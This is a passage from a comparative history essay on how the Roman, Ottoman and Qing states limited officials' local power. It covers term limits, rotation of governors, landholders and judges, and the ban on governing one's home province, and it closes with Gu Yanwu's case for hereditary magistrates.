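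These votes bypassed the yearly decision that had made generals depend on the senate. They also made it unclear when a command ended. Historians have proposed at least five dates for the legal expiry of Caesar's command in Gaul, from the spring of 50 BC to the spring of 49. Balsdon concludes that the command had no legal expiry date, because long commands under the Republic did not normally have an exact final day. As evidence, he points out that no ancient writer recorded one. If he is right, Caesar and his enemies were arguing over his recall without an end date that both sides had to accept.

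A general could do more for his soldiers than the Roman state did. Before Caesar's time, the treasury paid them only about 450 sesterces a year, by Devereaux's estimate, and it had no regular pension for them. The general divided the plunder and chose whom to promote, and if his men wanted land when they left the army, they needed him to get a law passed in Rome. When Pompey finished his eastern war, he gave each soldier 6,000 sesterces, more than thirteen years' pay at that rate. Each extra year in command gave a general more chances to reward his soldiers, and gave them more to lose if another man took over.

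Earlier historians also held that Marius began to fill the legions with landless volunteers in 107 BC, and that these men had only their general to rely on. François Cadiou, in *L'Armée imaginaire* (2018), argues that the evidence for an army of the poor is much weaker than it looks. The argument about plunder and rewards does not depend on the older view, since soldiers who owned farms would also want plunder and rewards after ten years away.

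But long service could also turn soldiers against a general. Lucullus commanded in the East from 74 BC, and Cassius Dio reports that people accused him of refusing to finish the war so that he could keep his command. Some of his men had been in the region since the 80s BC. They thought he was stingy with plunder, and eventually they refused to march. Dio says the same soldiers later served Pompey without trouble. Pompey had held his commands for five years and had a devoted army by the time he landed in Italy in 62 BC, but he dismissed it. The senate then held up land for his veterans, which helped push him into an alliance with Caesar.

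Caesar also had time to win over his officers. He had four legions in Gaul in 58 BC and ten by the end of 53, and the biographer Suetonius says that he doubled their pay. When he invaded Italy in January 49, after the senate had ordered him to give up his army, only one of his senior officers, Labienus, is known to have joined the other side. Sulla had led most of his troops for only a year or two when he marched on Rome in 88 BC because a law had transferred his command to Marius. His soldiers followed him, afraid that Marius would take other men to a profitable war, but the historian Appian says that all his officers except one quaestor, a junior magistrate, deserted him.

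### The laws of Pompey and Caesar

Roman politicians worried about elections as well as armies. Cassius Dio (*Roman History*, 40.46) describes candidates in 53 BC who outspent each other and then fought in the streets, once wounding the consul Calvinus. The consuls decreed that former consuls and praetors could not take a command abroad until five years after leaving office. They hoped men would lose their craze for office if it did not lead straight to power. The decree probably mattered financially too, because candidates borrowed heavily and counted on a province to repay the debt. Even Cicero, whom Devereaux treats as a model of honesty, legally made 2.2 million sesterces from a year in Cilicia, in southern Asia Minor.

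In 52 BC Pompey turned the decree into law. According to Cassius Dio (*Roman History*, 40.56), he was "not ashamed" to take Spain for another five years soon afterwards. He already governed Spain from near Rome, while his deputies commanded the legions.

The gap created a shortage of governors, so the senate had to call on men who had held office long before and never governed a province. It sent Cicero to Cilicia in 51 BC, twelve years after his consulship. He was so anxious to leave that he asked his friend Atticus to count his year from 31 July, the day he reached the province. Bibulus, consul in 59, also went to his province, Syria, in 51. Cassius Dio (*Roman History*, 40.30) says that this broke the five-year rule, but eight years had passed, so he seems to be mistaken. Many historians think that the new law also made Caesar easier to replace, since the senate no longer had to wait for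 men who were still in office. Balsdon doubts that it changed Caesar's prospects much.

After winning the civil war, Caesar passed his own law in 46 BC. It limited former praetors to one year in a province and former consuls to two consecutive years, and no one was to hold any command longer. Cassius Dio (*Roman History*, 43.25) writes that Caesar did this because, by ruling the Gauls for many years in succession, he had "conceived a greater desire for dominion and had increased the equipment of his force". Dio makes a similar point in the advice he later wrote for Maecenas. He wrote about 250 years after the event and cites no speech or letter of Caesar's, so the reasoning may be his own. Caesar also had a simpler motive, since he had reached supreme power through a long command and gained nothing by leaving the same path open to others.

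Caesar's law limiting governors' terms is not in doubt. Cicero praised it in 44 BC, a few months after Caesar's murder, and said that people had often called for such a limit even in the Republic's better days. Caesar had also made short terms workable again by raising the number of praetors to sixteen. But within months of the murder Mark Antony obtained a longer command, and in 43 BC he, Lepidus and Caesar's heir, the future Augustus, took joint power for five years.

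Voters had set aside the annual term for Caesar, as they had for Pompey, so the rule was not what put him in a position to conquer Italy. Rome did abandon the rule before it failed, but only because it did not work for large wars far away. A general who spent his first summer learning the country could hardly conquer it by the autumn. Balsdon's *Consular Provinces under the Late Republic II. Caesar's Gallic Command* records that in 56 BC Cicero urged the senate to let Caesar finish his work. The argument was reasonable, and Caesar then had seven more years to build up his army.

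The one-year term was not fully reliable even while it was in force. It gave a commander less time to bind an army to himself, but Sulla's soldiers needed little time to follow him when he marched on Rome in 88 BC, during his year as consul. Lepidus, the father of Antony's ally of the same name, was consul in 78 BC and led an army against the city in 77, at the start of his time as a governor. Only four years earlier, Sulla had strengthened the laws against governors who left their provinces with troops. Loyal forces defeated Lepidus.

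### Annual governors without armies

When the civil wars ended in 30 BC, Augustus commanded nearly all the legions. Three years later he divided the provinces between the senate and himself. The senate's governors were still chosen by lot for one-year terms. They were called proconsuls, and Cassius Dio says that they wore neither a sword nor military uniform. Augustus chose the governors of his own provinces, called them his legates, or envoys, and kept them for as long as he pleased. They wore the uniform and a sword, which carried the right to put soldiers to death. Pompey had governed Spain in a similar way, through deputies who owed their posts to him.

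Augustus restored the five-year gap between holding office in Rome and governing a province for the senate's governors. He also forbade both the senate's governors and his own to raise troops or collect extra money without permission. Cassius Dio reports that each governor had to leave as soon as his successor arrived and be back in Rome within three months. Before that, a governor who lingered could have made trouble for the next one. Dio says emperors later took control of the draw for provinces because some of the senate's governors had governed badly.

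Dio believed that Augustus divided the provinces so that senators would be unarmed while he alone had soldiers. By the end of Augustus's reign, only one of the empire's 25 legions, the one in Africa, still served under an annual proconsul. Caligula took that legion from the proconsul, Piso, when he divided the province.

The emperors kept the one-year term in provinces with no army that could threaten them. In the armed provinces they preferred to choose a man they trusted, watch him, and remove him if they stopped trusting him. These governors, called legates, often served about three years, though Tiberius left some in place far longer, because the frontier needed commanders who knew it. The emperors could take the risk of long commands because legates commanded in the emperor's name, and the soldiers swore loyalty to the emperor, who paid them. From AD 6 a special treasury also gave soldiers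 a bonus on discharge, so they no longer needed their general to find them land.

Drogula's *The Office of the Provincial Governor under the Roman Republic and Empire* finds that as emperors restricted governors' military power, governors turned more to their civil authority. A senator in Asia or Africa could still settle disputes between cities and win honour without commanding a legion.

The arrangement kept the peace among governors for most of two centuries, with one serious breakdown in the year after Nero's death in 68. Galba had governed part of Spain for eight years when he claimed the throne, which fits the fear of long tenures. But Vitellius reached the army of Lower Germany only around the start of December 68, and its soldiers proclaimed him emperor a month later. They had a grievance against Galba and wanted their own candidate, and Vitellius happened to be in command, so no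 term Rome ever used would have been short enough to prevent this.

A revolt in 238 shows how much the division of commands achieved. Rebels in Africa proclaimed the proconsul Gordian, who held a one-year post, emperor, and the senate recognised him. He had no legion, and the governor of neighbouring Numidia, who had one, defeated his supporters within about three weeks. A proconsul with an army might have lasted longer, whatever the length of his term.

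### Avidius Cassius and the ban on governing at home

Avidius Cassius combined everything that the Republic's rules had tried to keep apart. According to Smith's *A Dictionary of Greek and Roman biography and mythology*, he came from Cyrrhus in Syria and was the son of a rhetorician who had risen to govern Egypt. When the Parthians, who ruled Mesopotamia and Iran, attacked in the 160s, the emperor Marcus Aurelius sent his co-emperor Lucius Verus to the East. Verus stayed at Antioch to organise supplies and, in Cassius Dio's account, entrusted the armies to Cassius, who pursued the enemy to their capital. Cassius governed Syria, which had three legions, from about 166. Marcus later put him in charge of all of Roman Asia while Marcus himself fought on the Danube, and Cassius put down a revolt in Egypt.

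Smith says that Avidius Cassius served loyally for several years. In the spring of 175 he heard a false report that Marcus was dead. Dio adds that the emperor's wife, Faustina, had already asked Cassius to be ready to marry her and take power if Marcus died, a story that nobody can now check. Cassius declared himself emperor and did not withdraw when he learned the truth. Egypt joined him. According to Dio, Marcus was so alarmed that he made peace on the Danube against his will and did not tell the senate the terms. He summoned his son Commodus from Rome. After about three months a centurion and another junior officer killed Cassius and cut off his head to take to the emperor.

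Dio writes that Rome then forbade anyone to govern the province he came from, because Cassius had rebelled while governing Syria, which included his homeland. Dio was a boy at the time, and this part of his history survives only in later excerpts and summaries, but he spent his career among men to whom the law applied. Rome thus adopted the kind of avoidance rule that China already had, some seven centuries after adopting the annual term. The danger had appeared earlier, in 69, when Tiberius Julius Alexander, an Alexandrian who governed Egypt, was the first governor to have his legions swear loyalty to Vespasian. Vespasian won, so he had no reason to object.

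The conduct of Cassius's neighbour gives some support to Marcus's diagnosis. Martius Verus, who came from Toulouse in Gaul, had governed Cappadocia, the next province to the north, for about as long as Cassius had governed Syria. He stayed loyal and helped to end the revolt. If long tenure alone had made governors rebel, he should have been a danger too. But he had two legions and no authority over the rest of the East, so birthplace was not the only difference between the two men. The ban also had fewer drawbacks for Marcus than the alternatives. Shorter terms would have deprived him of experienced generals in the middle of a war, and smaller commands would have weakened the defence against Parthia.

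The ban did not prevent the next civil war. From 193 onwards, three governors fought for the throne, none of whom governed the province where he was born. Septimius Severus, a native of Africa who had commanded in Upper Pannonia for about two years, defeated the governors of Syria and Britain. He then divided Syria so that no governor there had more than two legions. The ban lasted, at least on paper. An imperial law of the 380s treated asking for a post in one's own province as sacrilege, unless the emperor offered it unprompted, so people were presumably still asking.

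## How did the Ottomans rotate governors, landholders and judges?

The Ottoman dynasty began around 1300 as one of several Turkish principalities on the Byzantine frontier, took Constantinople in 1453 and ruled until 1922. Its sultans relied mainly on rotation, and they applied it more widely than the governments of Rome or China did. China moved its magistrates but left local landlords in place, while in much of their empire the Ottomans also moved the men who lived off village taxes.

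### Land the sultan could take back

In most of Anatolia and parts of the Balkans, peasants paid many of their taxes to a cavalryman who held a timar, the right to the revenue of a piece of state-owned land. He kept order in his villages and fought in the sultan's campaigns, bringing armed followers if his income was large enough. This spared the treasury from collecting grain and small coin in thousands of villages and paying it out as wages.

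Rotation depended on the cavalryman not owning the land. A European nobleman usually inherited his estate and his tenants, so he kept most of his local power even if the king dismissed him from an office. The sultan could take away a timar holder's income and his authority over the villages with one order. Barkey cites an estimate by the historian Halil İnalcık that the state owned about 87% of the land at the height of Ottoman power.

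The sultan alone could also appoint and dismiss everyone who lived on a revenue grant, from the highest minister to the poorest cavalryman, though senior officers could propose names (Kunt 2003, in *Sultan, Dynasty and State in the Ottoman Empire*). A district governor commanded the timar holders of his district in war, but he was not their overlord. In the reign of Süleyman I (1520 to 1566), the government also reduced the power of senior provincial officials to grant timars, which made it harder for them to build a following.

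Earlier Muslim states had paid officers in a similar way. The Seljuks, who ruled much of the Middle East in the eleventh century, meant their grants to be revocable, but the grants became hereditary as the central government weakened. The Byzantines had a similar grant, the *pronoia*, which they revoked less often than the Ottomans revoked timars.

The sultans first had to gain control of the land. In the Balkans they persuaded Christian lords to give up their old rights and become timar holders, without making them convert to Islam. In Anatolia, Mehmed II (1451 to 1481) confiscated private estates and broke up religious endowments that families had used to shelter their property. The families' resistance forced his successor to slow the policy, but Selim I (1512 to 1520) resumed it. Where an old aristocracy was too strong, the government agreed to share an estate's revenue with the family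 that had owned it, so rotation was weakest in those places.

### Cavalrymen with and without a timar

A cavalryman who lost his timar through rotation needed an order from the sultan entitling him to another, and then had to find a suitable vacancy himself. Barkey puts the time without land at three to seven years, after which a man who had found nothing became a commoner again. The government still expected him to go on campaign while he waited, and bravery there improved his chances. Some men took up trade, and others gave presents and bribes to shorten the wait.

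Many cavalrymen nevertheless asked to rotate. The empire was still growing for much of this period, and a man who gave up a small timar could hope for a larger one. Barkey thinks they saw the system as a reward for merit more than as a form of control.

Barkey measured turnover using registers of timar grants for 1572, 1576 and 1582, and found that an average of 45% of officials rotated in those years. She does not give the total from which she calculated the percentage. Because the registers recorded grants, the figure may describe the men listed in them better than it describes all timar holders. Three years are also too few to represent a whole century, and there are no reliable empire-wide statistics to check them against.

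Turnover was already high more than a century earlier. Şimşir (2026), in *Causes Behind the Dismissal of Ottoman Timar Holders*, examined records of 406 estates in the mid-fifteenth-century Balkans. Most holders kept their estates for one to three years, and one estate near Prilep, in what is now North Macedonia, changed hands five times in four years. The records give reasons for 102 departures, and by far the most common was failure of military duty, with 32 cases. One cavalryman, Küçük Karaca, reached the siege of Novo Brdo, a Serbian mining town, after the town had fallen in June 1455, and lost his estate that August.

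These reasons make the system look less like a fixed schedule. Holding an estate for too long was one of the eleven causes Şimşir found, but most of the others were faults, misfortunes or the holder's own choice. Sixteen men refused a timar, resigned or moved to another post. When a holder grew too old to fight, the government usually let his sons take over, so it could treat a timar as family property as long as the family still supplied a soldier.

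Şimşir also argues that insecurity kept men away from war, because a cavalryman who expected to lose his estate soon preferred to save its revenue rather than spend it on a campaign. His main evidence is that holders with good incomes stayed at home too, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. But the causes could run the other way, since men who missed campaigns lost their estates and so had short tenures. Barkey thinks the hope of a better estate kept men fighting. Both effects are plausible, because a man without a timar had good reason to show courage, while a man who already had one might prefer to keep his money.

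### Governors and their households

Above the timar holders, a district governor ran a *sancak* and a governor-general ran a province made up of several *sancaks*. Governors' terms became much shorter in the late sixteenth century. Aydın and Günalan (2011), in *Ruus Defterlerine Göre XVI. Yüzyılda Osmanlı Eyalet Teşkilatı ve Gelişimi*, a Turkish study of provincial appointments, cite figures from Metin Kunt's earlier research. The share of governors-general who stayed in one province for more than three years fell from 30.8% between 1568 and 1574 to 6.7% between 1578 and 1588, and by the seventeenth century the average stay was about a year. Barkey, who also draws on Kunt, reports that close to 60% of governors-general in the 1630s lost their posts within a year.

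District governors had somewhat longer terms, but around 1570 the government already dismissed 70% of them within three years, and it could do so at any time of year. Kunt found that they usually stayed within one general region, even as their terms shortened, which weakens the idea that rotation made every official a stranger. A governor who served in three neighbouring districts in six years could learn the local language and get to know the leading families, much as a Qing magistrate could after decades in Shandong.

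The government reappointed governors-general fairly quickly and gave them other revenues, known as fodder money, while they waited. District governors, by contrast, had longer and longer gaps between posts. Palace officers increasingly took district posts, and Kunt found that by the seventeenth century only about a quarter of district governors came from the lower provincial ranks.

A governor could take part of his power base with him when he was transferred. Aydın and Günalan describe how governors-general bought and trained slaves in residences modelled on the sultan's palace, and chose many of their own staff. These men depended on their master wherever he went, so a transfer did little to separate them from him. Hasan Pasha, who governed Baghdad from 1704 until the 1720s, set up a school there for about 200 boys, most of them slaves from the Caucasus and some from local noble families.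 Its graduates took over the highest offices in the city. Hasan's long tenure gave his household time to become established in Baghdad, which a series of one-year posts might have prevented.

The sultans also dismissed officials quickly in the capital. Sokollu Mehmed Pasha was grand vizier (chief minister) for about fifteen years, until his assassination in 1579. According to Kunt, he had put his own men in so many high offices that he practically ruled the empire. Murad III (reigned 1574 to 1595) inherited him as grand vizier and seems to have resented him. After Sokollu's death, the sultan changed grand viziers much more often and passed the post back and forth among a few candidates.

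Some of the most dangerous governors were the sultans' own sons, who traditionally governed provinces in Anatolia. Kunt notes that the princes' sons and sons-in-law often held the neighbouring districts. By about 1510 the five sons of Bayezid II controlled large parts of the region, and several governors there were more loyal to a prince than to the sultan. One of the sons, the future Selim I, raised troops in the Balkans and forced his father from the throne in 1512. He then spent years fighting his brothers and had their sons killed. After 1595 no sultan sent a prince to govern a province. Kunt attributes this to circumstances such as the princes' ages rather than deliberate reform. The change removed a powerful kind of governor but left future sultans without experience of government.

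### Judges

The Ottoman judge (*kadi*) applied both Islamic law and the sultan's decrees, and settled disputes between peasants and the officials who taxed them. Because his authority came partly from religion, he could have become an independent local figure. In Nishapur, in medieval Iran, a few learned families had dominated the city for generations, and the Mongols had left judges in place in the lands they conquered. The Ottomans instead moved ordinary judges around the empire, so one man might serve in Kayseri, Kütahya and Baghdad.

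Judges, unlike governors, had fixed terms, which fell from three years to two, then to twenty months, and by the eighteenth century to eighteen months. Under an imperial order of 1597, judges in small towns were to keep their posts for two full years, and new candidates had to wait three years for an appointment.

Between posts, a judge lost the court fees he lived on. He was supposed to spend the time in Istanbul with a senior scholar, who then reported on his progress, and he had to pay for his lodging and attend ceremonies there. The most senior judges received allowances or other posts during these gaps, but few ordinary judges got any help. Barkey blames the resulting poverty for the judges' exploitation of the peasants.

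Judges' terms became shorter as the number of applicants grew. Religious schools were one of the few ways for a peasant's son to rise, and in the sixteenth century they produced far more graduates than there were courts. The government divided districts to create new posts and gave out honorary ranks, but above all it shortened terms so that more men could have a turn. İnalcık, whose research Barkey uses here, treats judges' rotation as a response to this overcrowding.

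Senior members of the religious hierarchy could nominate candidates for posts, and they used this power to build their own networks. By the eighteenth century, a few great families strongly influenced who was promoted. Rotation had kept judges from settling among the peasants, but their careers now depended on patrons in the capital, some of whom had inherited their influence.

### Did rotation prevent revolts?

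Barkey contrasts the Ottoman Empire with France and other parts of Europe, where hereditary nobles sometimes led their peasants against the king. In her account, nobles and peasants could cooperate because their families had known each other for generations. An Ottoman cavalryman expected to leave his village after a few years and spent part of each year at war, so peasants had little reason to follow him into a rebellion, and he had little reason to trust them. Barkey finds plenty of discontent in the court records, including peasants' complaints about cavalrymen, but very little joint action.

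The comparison supports Barkey's case, but rotation was only one difference between the two societies. Ottoman cavalrymen also lacked private land, castles and a hereditary title, and any of these differences might explain why they did not lead peasant armies. A better test would compare Ottoman districts where cavalrymen rotated with districts where families had kept their land. Barkey describes both kinds of district but lacks the figures on heredity and rotation to compare them systematically.

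Barkey links rotation to a shortage of posts, which also makes it harder to see as a deliberate plan. Mehmed II turned private land into state land partly to have more estates to give out, and dismissing one holder created an opening for another. Barkey calls the gain in central control a by-product of this crisis management. For governors and governors-general, however, she describes short terms and limits on patronage as intentional. The two claims could both be true if sultans began rotating officials to share out scarce posts and continued in order to keep control, but motives are hard to infer from lists of appointments.

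R. A. Abu-el-Haj (1986) makes a similar objection in *Metin Kunt, The Sultan's Servants*, a review of the book that supplied many of the figures on governors. Kunt relied mainly on appointment registers, which give the dates of appointment and dismissal but not the reasons. Abu-el-Haj had reconstructed the careers of about 2,000 later officials from some 20,000 entries in several kinds of record, and almost always found at least one contemporary opinion about why an appointment began or ended. He also criticised Kunt for treating Ottoman writers of the period as neutral observers. Koçi Bey, for example, who complained to the sultan about short terms, was a palace official with a stake in restoring the old order.

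The criticism does not overturn the counts, but they may have another explanation. Abu-el-Haj suggests that provincial governorships were losing importance, and that members of the ruling class treated offices as sources of income that they could buy and sell. If so, short terms may have been more a way to share out revenue than a way to control dangerous men. Koçi Bey's claim that governors had once stayed in post for twenty or thirty years should be treated with caution, because he had not seen that age himself. Linda Darling's *Historicizing the Ottoman Timar System* (2017) also finds that the well-known complaints about the decline of timars rest on a very short-term view.

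Exceptions to rotation are a further difficulty. Some powerful families kept their land on condition that they sent soldiers, and some cavalrymen paid bribes so that their sons could succeed them. Barkey thinks such deals still strengthened the sultan because each family had to bargain with him for its tenure. This may be true of many of the deals, but if both rotation and exemption from it count as signs of central control, it is hard to say what evidence would show that control was failing.

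One family with an exemption did become dangerous. The Canbolads held the district of Kilis, near Aleppo, as hereditary lords, and in 1606 Canboladoğlu Ali Pasha controlled much of northern Syria. He promised the government more than 16,000 men for its war against Iran and asked for fourteen high posts for himself and his followers. The grand vizier defeated him in 1607. Barkey groups him with the bandit chiefs, many of them former mercenaries, whom the government appointed as governors when it needed their troops and crushed when it did not. These men wanted offices from the sultan and seldom tried to overthrow him, which fits her claim that everyone sought advancement from the capital.

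But governors with short terms also rebelled. In 1658 Abaza Hasan Pasha, governor of Aleppo, and other governors marched against the grand vizier, Köprülü Mehmed Pasha, and demanded his removal. Kunt judges that defeating them took all the resources of the state. The rebels did not need strong ties to the peasants, because they brought their own households and hired soldiers. Frequent dismissal may even have united them by giving them the same grievance.

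### Why landholders stopped rotating and judges did not

The timar system declined because armies changed. In the war against the Habsburgs from 1593 to 1606, Ottoman cavalry struggled against infantry with muskets, and timar holders were reluctant to become musketeers. The government hired foot soldiers from the countryside and enlarged the janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry. It needed cash to pay them, so it had less use for a system that gave village taxes directly to cavalrymen. Tax farmers, who paid the treasury for the right to collect a tax and kept anything they collected above that sum, gradually took over the land.

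In Barkey's account, Murad IV (1623 to 1640) reorganised the timars one last time, and the government then abandoned them. Large holders stayed on their land and small ones dropped out. The system probably ended more slowly than this suggests. According to Abu-el-Haj, government registers from the late seventeenth century contain complaints about timar holders who missed campaigns, and the government was still dismissing some of them. It formally abolished the system only in 1831.

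Judges kept rotating well into the nineteenth century. No new technology replaced them, and the government needed them more than before because they took over some of the work that timar holders had done in the countryside. There were still more candidates than court posts, and the great religious families had learned to advance their relatives within the existing system.

The difference suggests that rotation survived where the work still mattered. The sultans stopped rotating cavalrymen because they no longer needed them, not because they had decided that settled cavalrymen were safe. Whoever collected the taxes in their place did not have to move.

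### Life-term tax farms and the rise of the notables

Tax farmers had usually bought contracts for one to three years. In 1695, the government began to sell tax farms for life to raise money for a long war against Austria, Venice and their allies. The buyer of such a contract, called a *malikâne*, paid a large sum at once, often several times the expected yearly profit, and then a fixed amount each year. The government also argued that a tax farmer with a lifelong interest in a village would not ruin it as a short-term one might, which is the opposite of the reasoning behind rotation.

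Many buyers were officials, officers and religious dignitaries in Istanbul who never visited the villages. They leased tax collection to local agents, often notables known as *ayan*. The tax contracts gave these men a legal claim on the peasants' money. In theory the sultan could take a contract back, but he would then have had to find another buyer and someone else who knew the villages.

Short terms helped the notables too. A governor who might leave within a year, or who was away at war, often relied on a local man as his deputy. Kunt, who studied the governors, saw this dependence as one source of the notables' power in the eighteenth century. Abu-el-Haj replied that the Ottomans had always governed through local elites, so the existence of such elites alone explains little. The role the central government gave them was perhaps new. During the eighteenth century it asked notables to raise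 troops and supplies for its wars, and some became governors themselves.

By the second half of the eighteenth century a few families controlled whole regions. The Çapanoğlu family dominated part of central Anatolia, the Caniklizade family part of the Black Sea coast, and members of the Jalili family governed Mosul for much of the time between 1726 and 1834. In 1808 a notable from the Danube, Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, marched on Istanbul, put Mahmud II on the throne and became grand vizier. He had the sultan accept an agreement that recognised the position of leading notables in return for their loyalty and help raising troops and taxes. Alemdar died in a janissary revolt that November, and Mahmud spent much of the next two decades breaking the notables' power.

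### Hacı Mustafa Pasha at Belgrade

Selim III (1789 to 1807) had already tried to regain control of the provinces, including in Belgrade. The Ottomans had recovered the city from Austria in 1791. Local janissaries had taken over villages and extorted money from the Serbian peasants, and the government barred them from returning. Many of them joined Pasvanoğlu Osman, a notable who had taken control of Vidin, further down the Danube.

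*In the Name of the Sultan* (Zens, 2012) shows how unusual Selim's choice of governor was. Most high officials in the Balkans at the time were wealthy notables with their own troops, but in 1793 Selim appointed Hacı Mustafa Pasha, a career official who had been a superintendent of building works. The grand vizier recommended him as an old and faithful servant, religious, temperate and honest. Sources disagree on the appointment date, but Zens relies on the grand vizier's own document, which points to July 1793.

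Hacı Mustafa stayed for eight years, much longer than the governors of the 1630s. He was also governor of Rumelia, the large Balkan province, in 1797 and 1798, according to Savić's *Marašli Ali-paša, beogradski muhafiz i mutesarif*, a Serbian article on a later governor of Belgrade. Selim seems to have wanted a loyal man from outside the region and was willing to leave him there. This was closer to how the Roman emperors treated their legates than to rotation.

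The weakness of this choice was that a governor without local followers had to find soldiers. Hacı Mustafa worked with the Serbian village leaders and let them arm their men against Pasvanoğlu, so he ended up building local support among Christians whom the government did not normally arm. The army Selim sent against Vidin in 1798, which foreign diplomats put at 100,000 men or more, failed to take the town. When France invaded Egypt that summer, Selim needed his troops elsewhere, and he soon pardoned Pasvanoğlu and allowed the janissaries back into Belgrade.

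In 1801, while most of the governor Hacı Mustafa's troops were away fighting Pasvanoğlu, the janissaries killed him in the fortress. Four of their leaders divided the province among themselves. Selim could not spare an army to remove them, so he appointed the successor they had asked for, a former janissary officer who did as they wished.

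## Did local power disappear, or pass to the people who stayed?

Critics of rotation have long argued that it only passes local power to the people who stay. In Qing China those people were clerks, runners and minor officials whom the capital hardly knew. In parts of the Ottoman Empire they were soldiers, which made them much more dangerous to the sultan.

### Who ran a Qing county

A new Qing magistrate was responsible for every tax payment and lawsuit in a county he had usually never seen before, and he often left within a year. Clerks, who worked in sections modelled on the six ministries in Beijing, did most of the paperwork. They drafted orders, wrote down testimony and kept the tax registers. Runners delivered summonses, arrested suspects, guarded the jail and pressed households for unpaid taxes. Both groups usually came from the county or nearby.

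The law limited a clerk to five years' service, but many stayed on under another name or passed the job to a relative. From the 1660s the state paid clerks no salary, so they lived on fees for handling documents. A clerk who had spent years learning which family really farmed which field had good reason to keep that knowledge to himself. The magistrate could dismiss him, but he then needed someone else who understood the registers, and the most likely candidates were the clerk's colleagues and relatives.

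Reed (2000), in *Talons and Teeth*, used the archives of Ba county in Sichuan to study clerks and runners, and found organised, systematic administration. Officials and local gentlemen had described them as corrupt vermin, and historians before Reed generally accepted that they worked haphazardly and for themselves. Reed agrees that some of them earned their reputation. Their practices often broke the formal law, but in Reed's account local government could not have worked without them. This makes clerks look less like thieves but more entrenched, since a group with settled routines is harder to replace than a few dishonest men. The archives come from a single county, so other places may have differed.

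A magistrate could bring private secretaries with him, hired at his own expense. They usually included an expert in law and another in taxation, and they checked the clerks' drafts before he approved them. Wang Huizu, who worked as a private secretary for 34 years before becoming a magistrate, wrote in a handbook of the 1780s that a secretary's job was to assist the official and watch the clerks. The official had too much to do to watch everyone, while the clerks put their energy into finding what he had overlooked. Secretaries were normally outsiders too, and many came from Shaoxing, a prefecture in Zhejiang province. Because they moved between employers, they tended to know the law better than the county where they were working.

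Some of the people who stayed held official posts. Brown's *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up* (2025) studies the yin-yang officers, diviners whom the Qing employed in counties and prefectures and exempted from the avoidance rule. The magistrate nominated a literate man skilled in divination, and the Board of Rites in Beijing approved him. The officer chose lucky days for ceremonies and building work, supervised the local fortune-tellers and helped to police unorthodox religion. He had no salary and lived mainly on fees, some from the diviners he supervised. Nanbu county in Sichuan had twelve officials, and four of them, including the yin-yang officer, were religious or technical specialists.

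Yin-yang officers seem to have stayed much longer than magistrates. The records of Changtai county, Fujian, list four yin-yang officers and nine magistrates between 1648 and 1687, an average of about ten years for each officer and just over four for each magistrate. Brown warns that the lists probably leave out temporary magistrates and perhaps some diviners. In Xi county, Henan, seven generations of the Meng family had held the post for more than 150 years by 1799. Sons who took over had to register with the government, but in 1885 the Board of Rites complained that some were serving on their dead fathers' papers. It also found that county authorities had hidden that other men's documents had been rejected.

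On a magistrate's first day, his yin-yang officer announced the hour as the magistrate took his seat in the main hall. According to one handbook for magistrates, the officer also looked after the reception hall, kept out people who had no business there and recorded visitors while the magistrate was away. Each year he organised the ceremony at which the magistrate struck a clay ox to welcome the spring. Unlike a newly arrived magistrate, he knew what the local crowd expected to see. Brown calls magistrates outsiders who depended on insiders.

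The diviners are weaker evidence than the clerks for a transfer of power. Brown describes no yin-yang officer setting taxes, and the post had existed since the Mongols ruled China. Regulations also forbade these officers to move into other kinds of work, which may explain their long service better than anything magistrates did. But the 1885 complaint shows how little officials in the capital knew about who held the lowest posts.

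### Gu Yanwu's case for hereditary magistrates

Gu Yanwu (1613–1682), a scholar who saw the Ming dynasty fall and refused to serve the Qing, blamed the system of appointments for the clerks' power. He quoted the Song dynasty writer Ye Shi, who had remarked that officials no longer held hereditary fiefs but clerks did. Gu wrote that clerkships passed from father to son and from elder brother to younger. The most cunning clerks rose to be scribes in higher offices, where they could interfere with the counties. Officials moved too often to know what was going on.

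Gu's best example was the Board of Revenue in the capital. The Ming had barred men from Suzhou, Songjiang and Zhejiang from serving there, because those regions paid so much tax that the government feared these men would cheat. Gu wrote that by his time the clerks in all thirteen of the board's offices were natives of Shaoxing, in Zhejiang.

Gu set out his remedy in a group of essays on the commandery and district system, in which appointed officials had replaced feudal lords in the third century BCE. He thought feudalism had failed because the lords held too much power, and the newer system was failing because the emperor kept too much. Emperors set inspectors over magistrates, and governors over both, believing this protected the people. Magistrates then spent their time trying to avoid mistakes and felt lucky to get a transfer. Gu compared the emperor to a man who hires one servant to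 mind his horses, another to handle the hay and a third to oversee them both, while the horses grow thinner. The man would do better to pick one good groom, reward him if the horses grew fat and beat him if they did not.

Gu wanted to raise magistrates from the seventh rank to the fifth and choose them from within a thousand *li* (about 580 kilometres), so that they would understand local customs. A competent magistrate would be confirmed after three years on probation, receive an honorary title after six and a letter from the emperor after nine, and be given a higher salary and the post for life after twelve. When he grew too old or ill to serve, he could put forward a son or younger brother, or recommend someone else, and the new man would start on probation. The magistrate would settle permanently in the county and choose nearly all his staff, mostly from local people. If he ruined the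 office through greed, he could be put to death.

Gu expected the plan to work because people care more about their own families than about the emperor or the public. A magistrate who saw the county as his family's property would repair its walls, keep its granaries full and defend it. Gu recalled that rebels such as Huang Chao had crossed the Tang empire in the ninth century as if nobody lived there. Wu points out in *Striving for Democracy* that Gu was rejecting the idea behind the existing system, that everyone should work selflessly for the emperor as the representative of the public good. Gu's plan also dealt with the clerks, because a magistrate who hoped to leave the county to his son would have the time and the motive to learn what was in the registers.

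Gu's hereditary magistrate, with his own staff and control over local taxes, is exactly the kind of entrenched official that short terms and avoidance rules were meant to prevent. Wu, who admires the plan, concedes that it might have made room for separatist regimes and that no other local office would have balanced the magistrate's power. Gu argued that one county was too small to raise a rebel army, and that if it tried, the prefect above it could put down the revolt with men from neighbouring counties. The prefect, who would oversee three to six counties, would be replaced every three years, and a censor would tour the region annually. If the prefect rebelled, Gu expected the magistrates under him not to join, because they would be risking posts that their sons stood to inherit. Gu thus kept short terms only for the officials who could do the most damage.

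Other parts of his argument undermine this answer. He expected counties to form alliances against invaders and rebels, but an alliance strong enough to stop Huang Chao could also have refused the emperor's taxes. He also wanted to abolish the provincial offices, which might have organised a response. As proof that rebellion was not worthwhile, he cited the Yang family of Bozhou, hereditary lords in the south-west for some eight centuries, whom the Ming destroyed in 1600. But contemporaries put the army needed for that campaign at more than 200,000 men. The annual censor would also have arrived as a stranger and relied on people the magistrate had chosen for information, much as magistrates already relied on their clerks.

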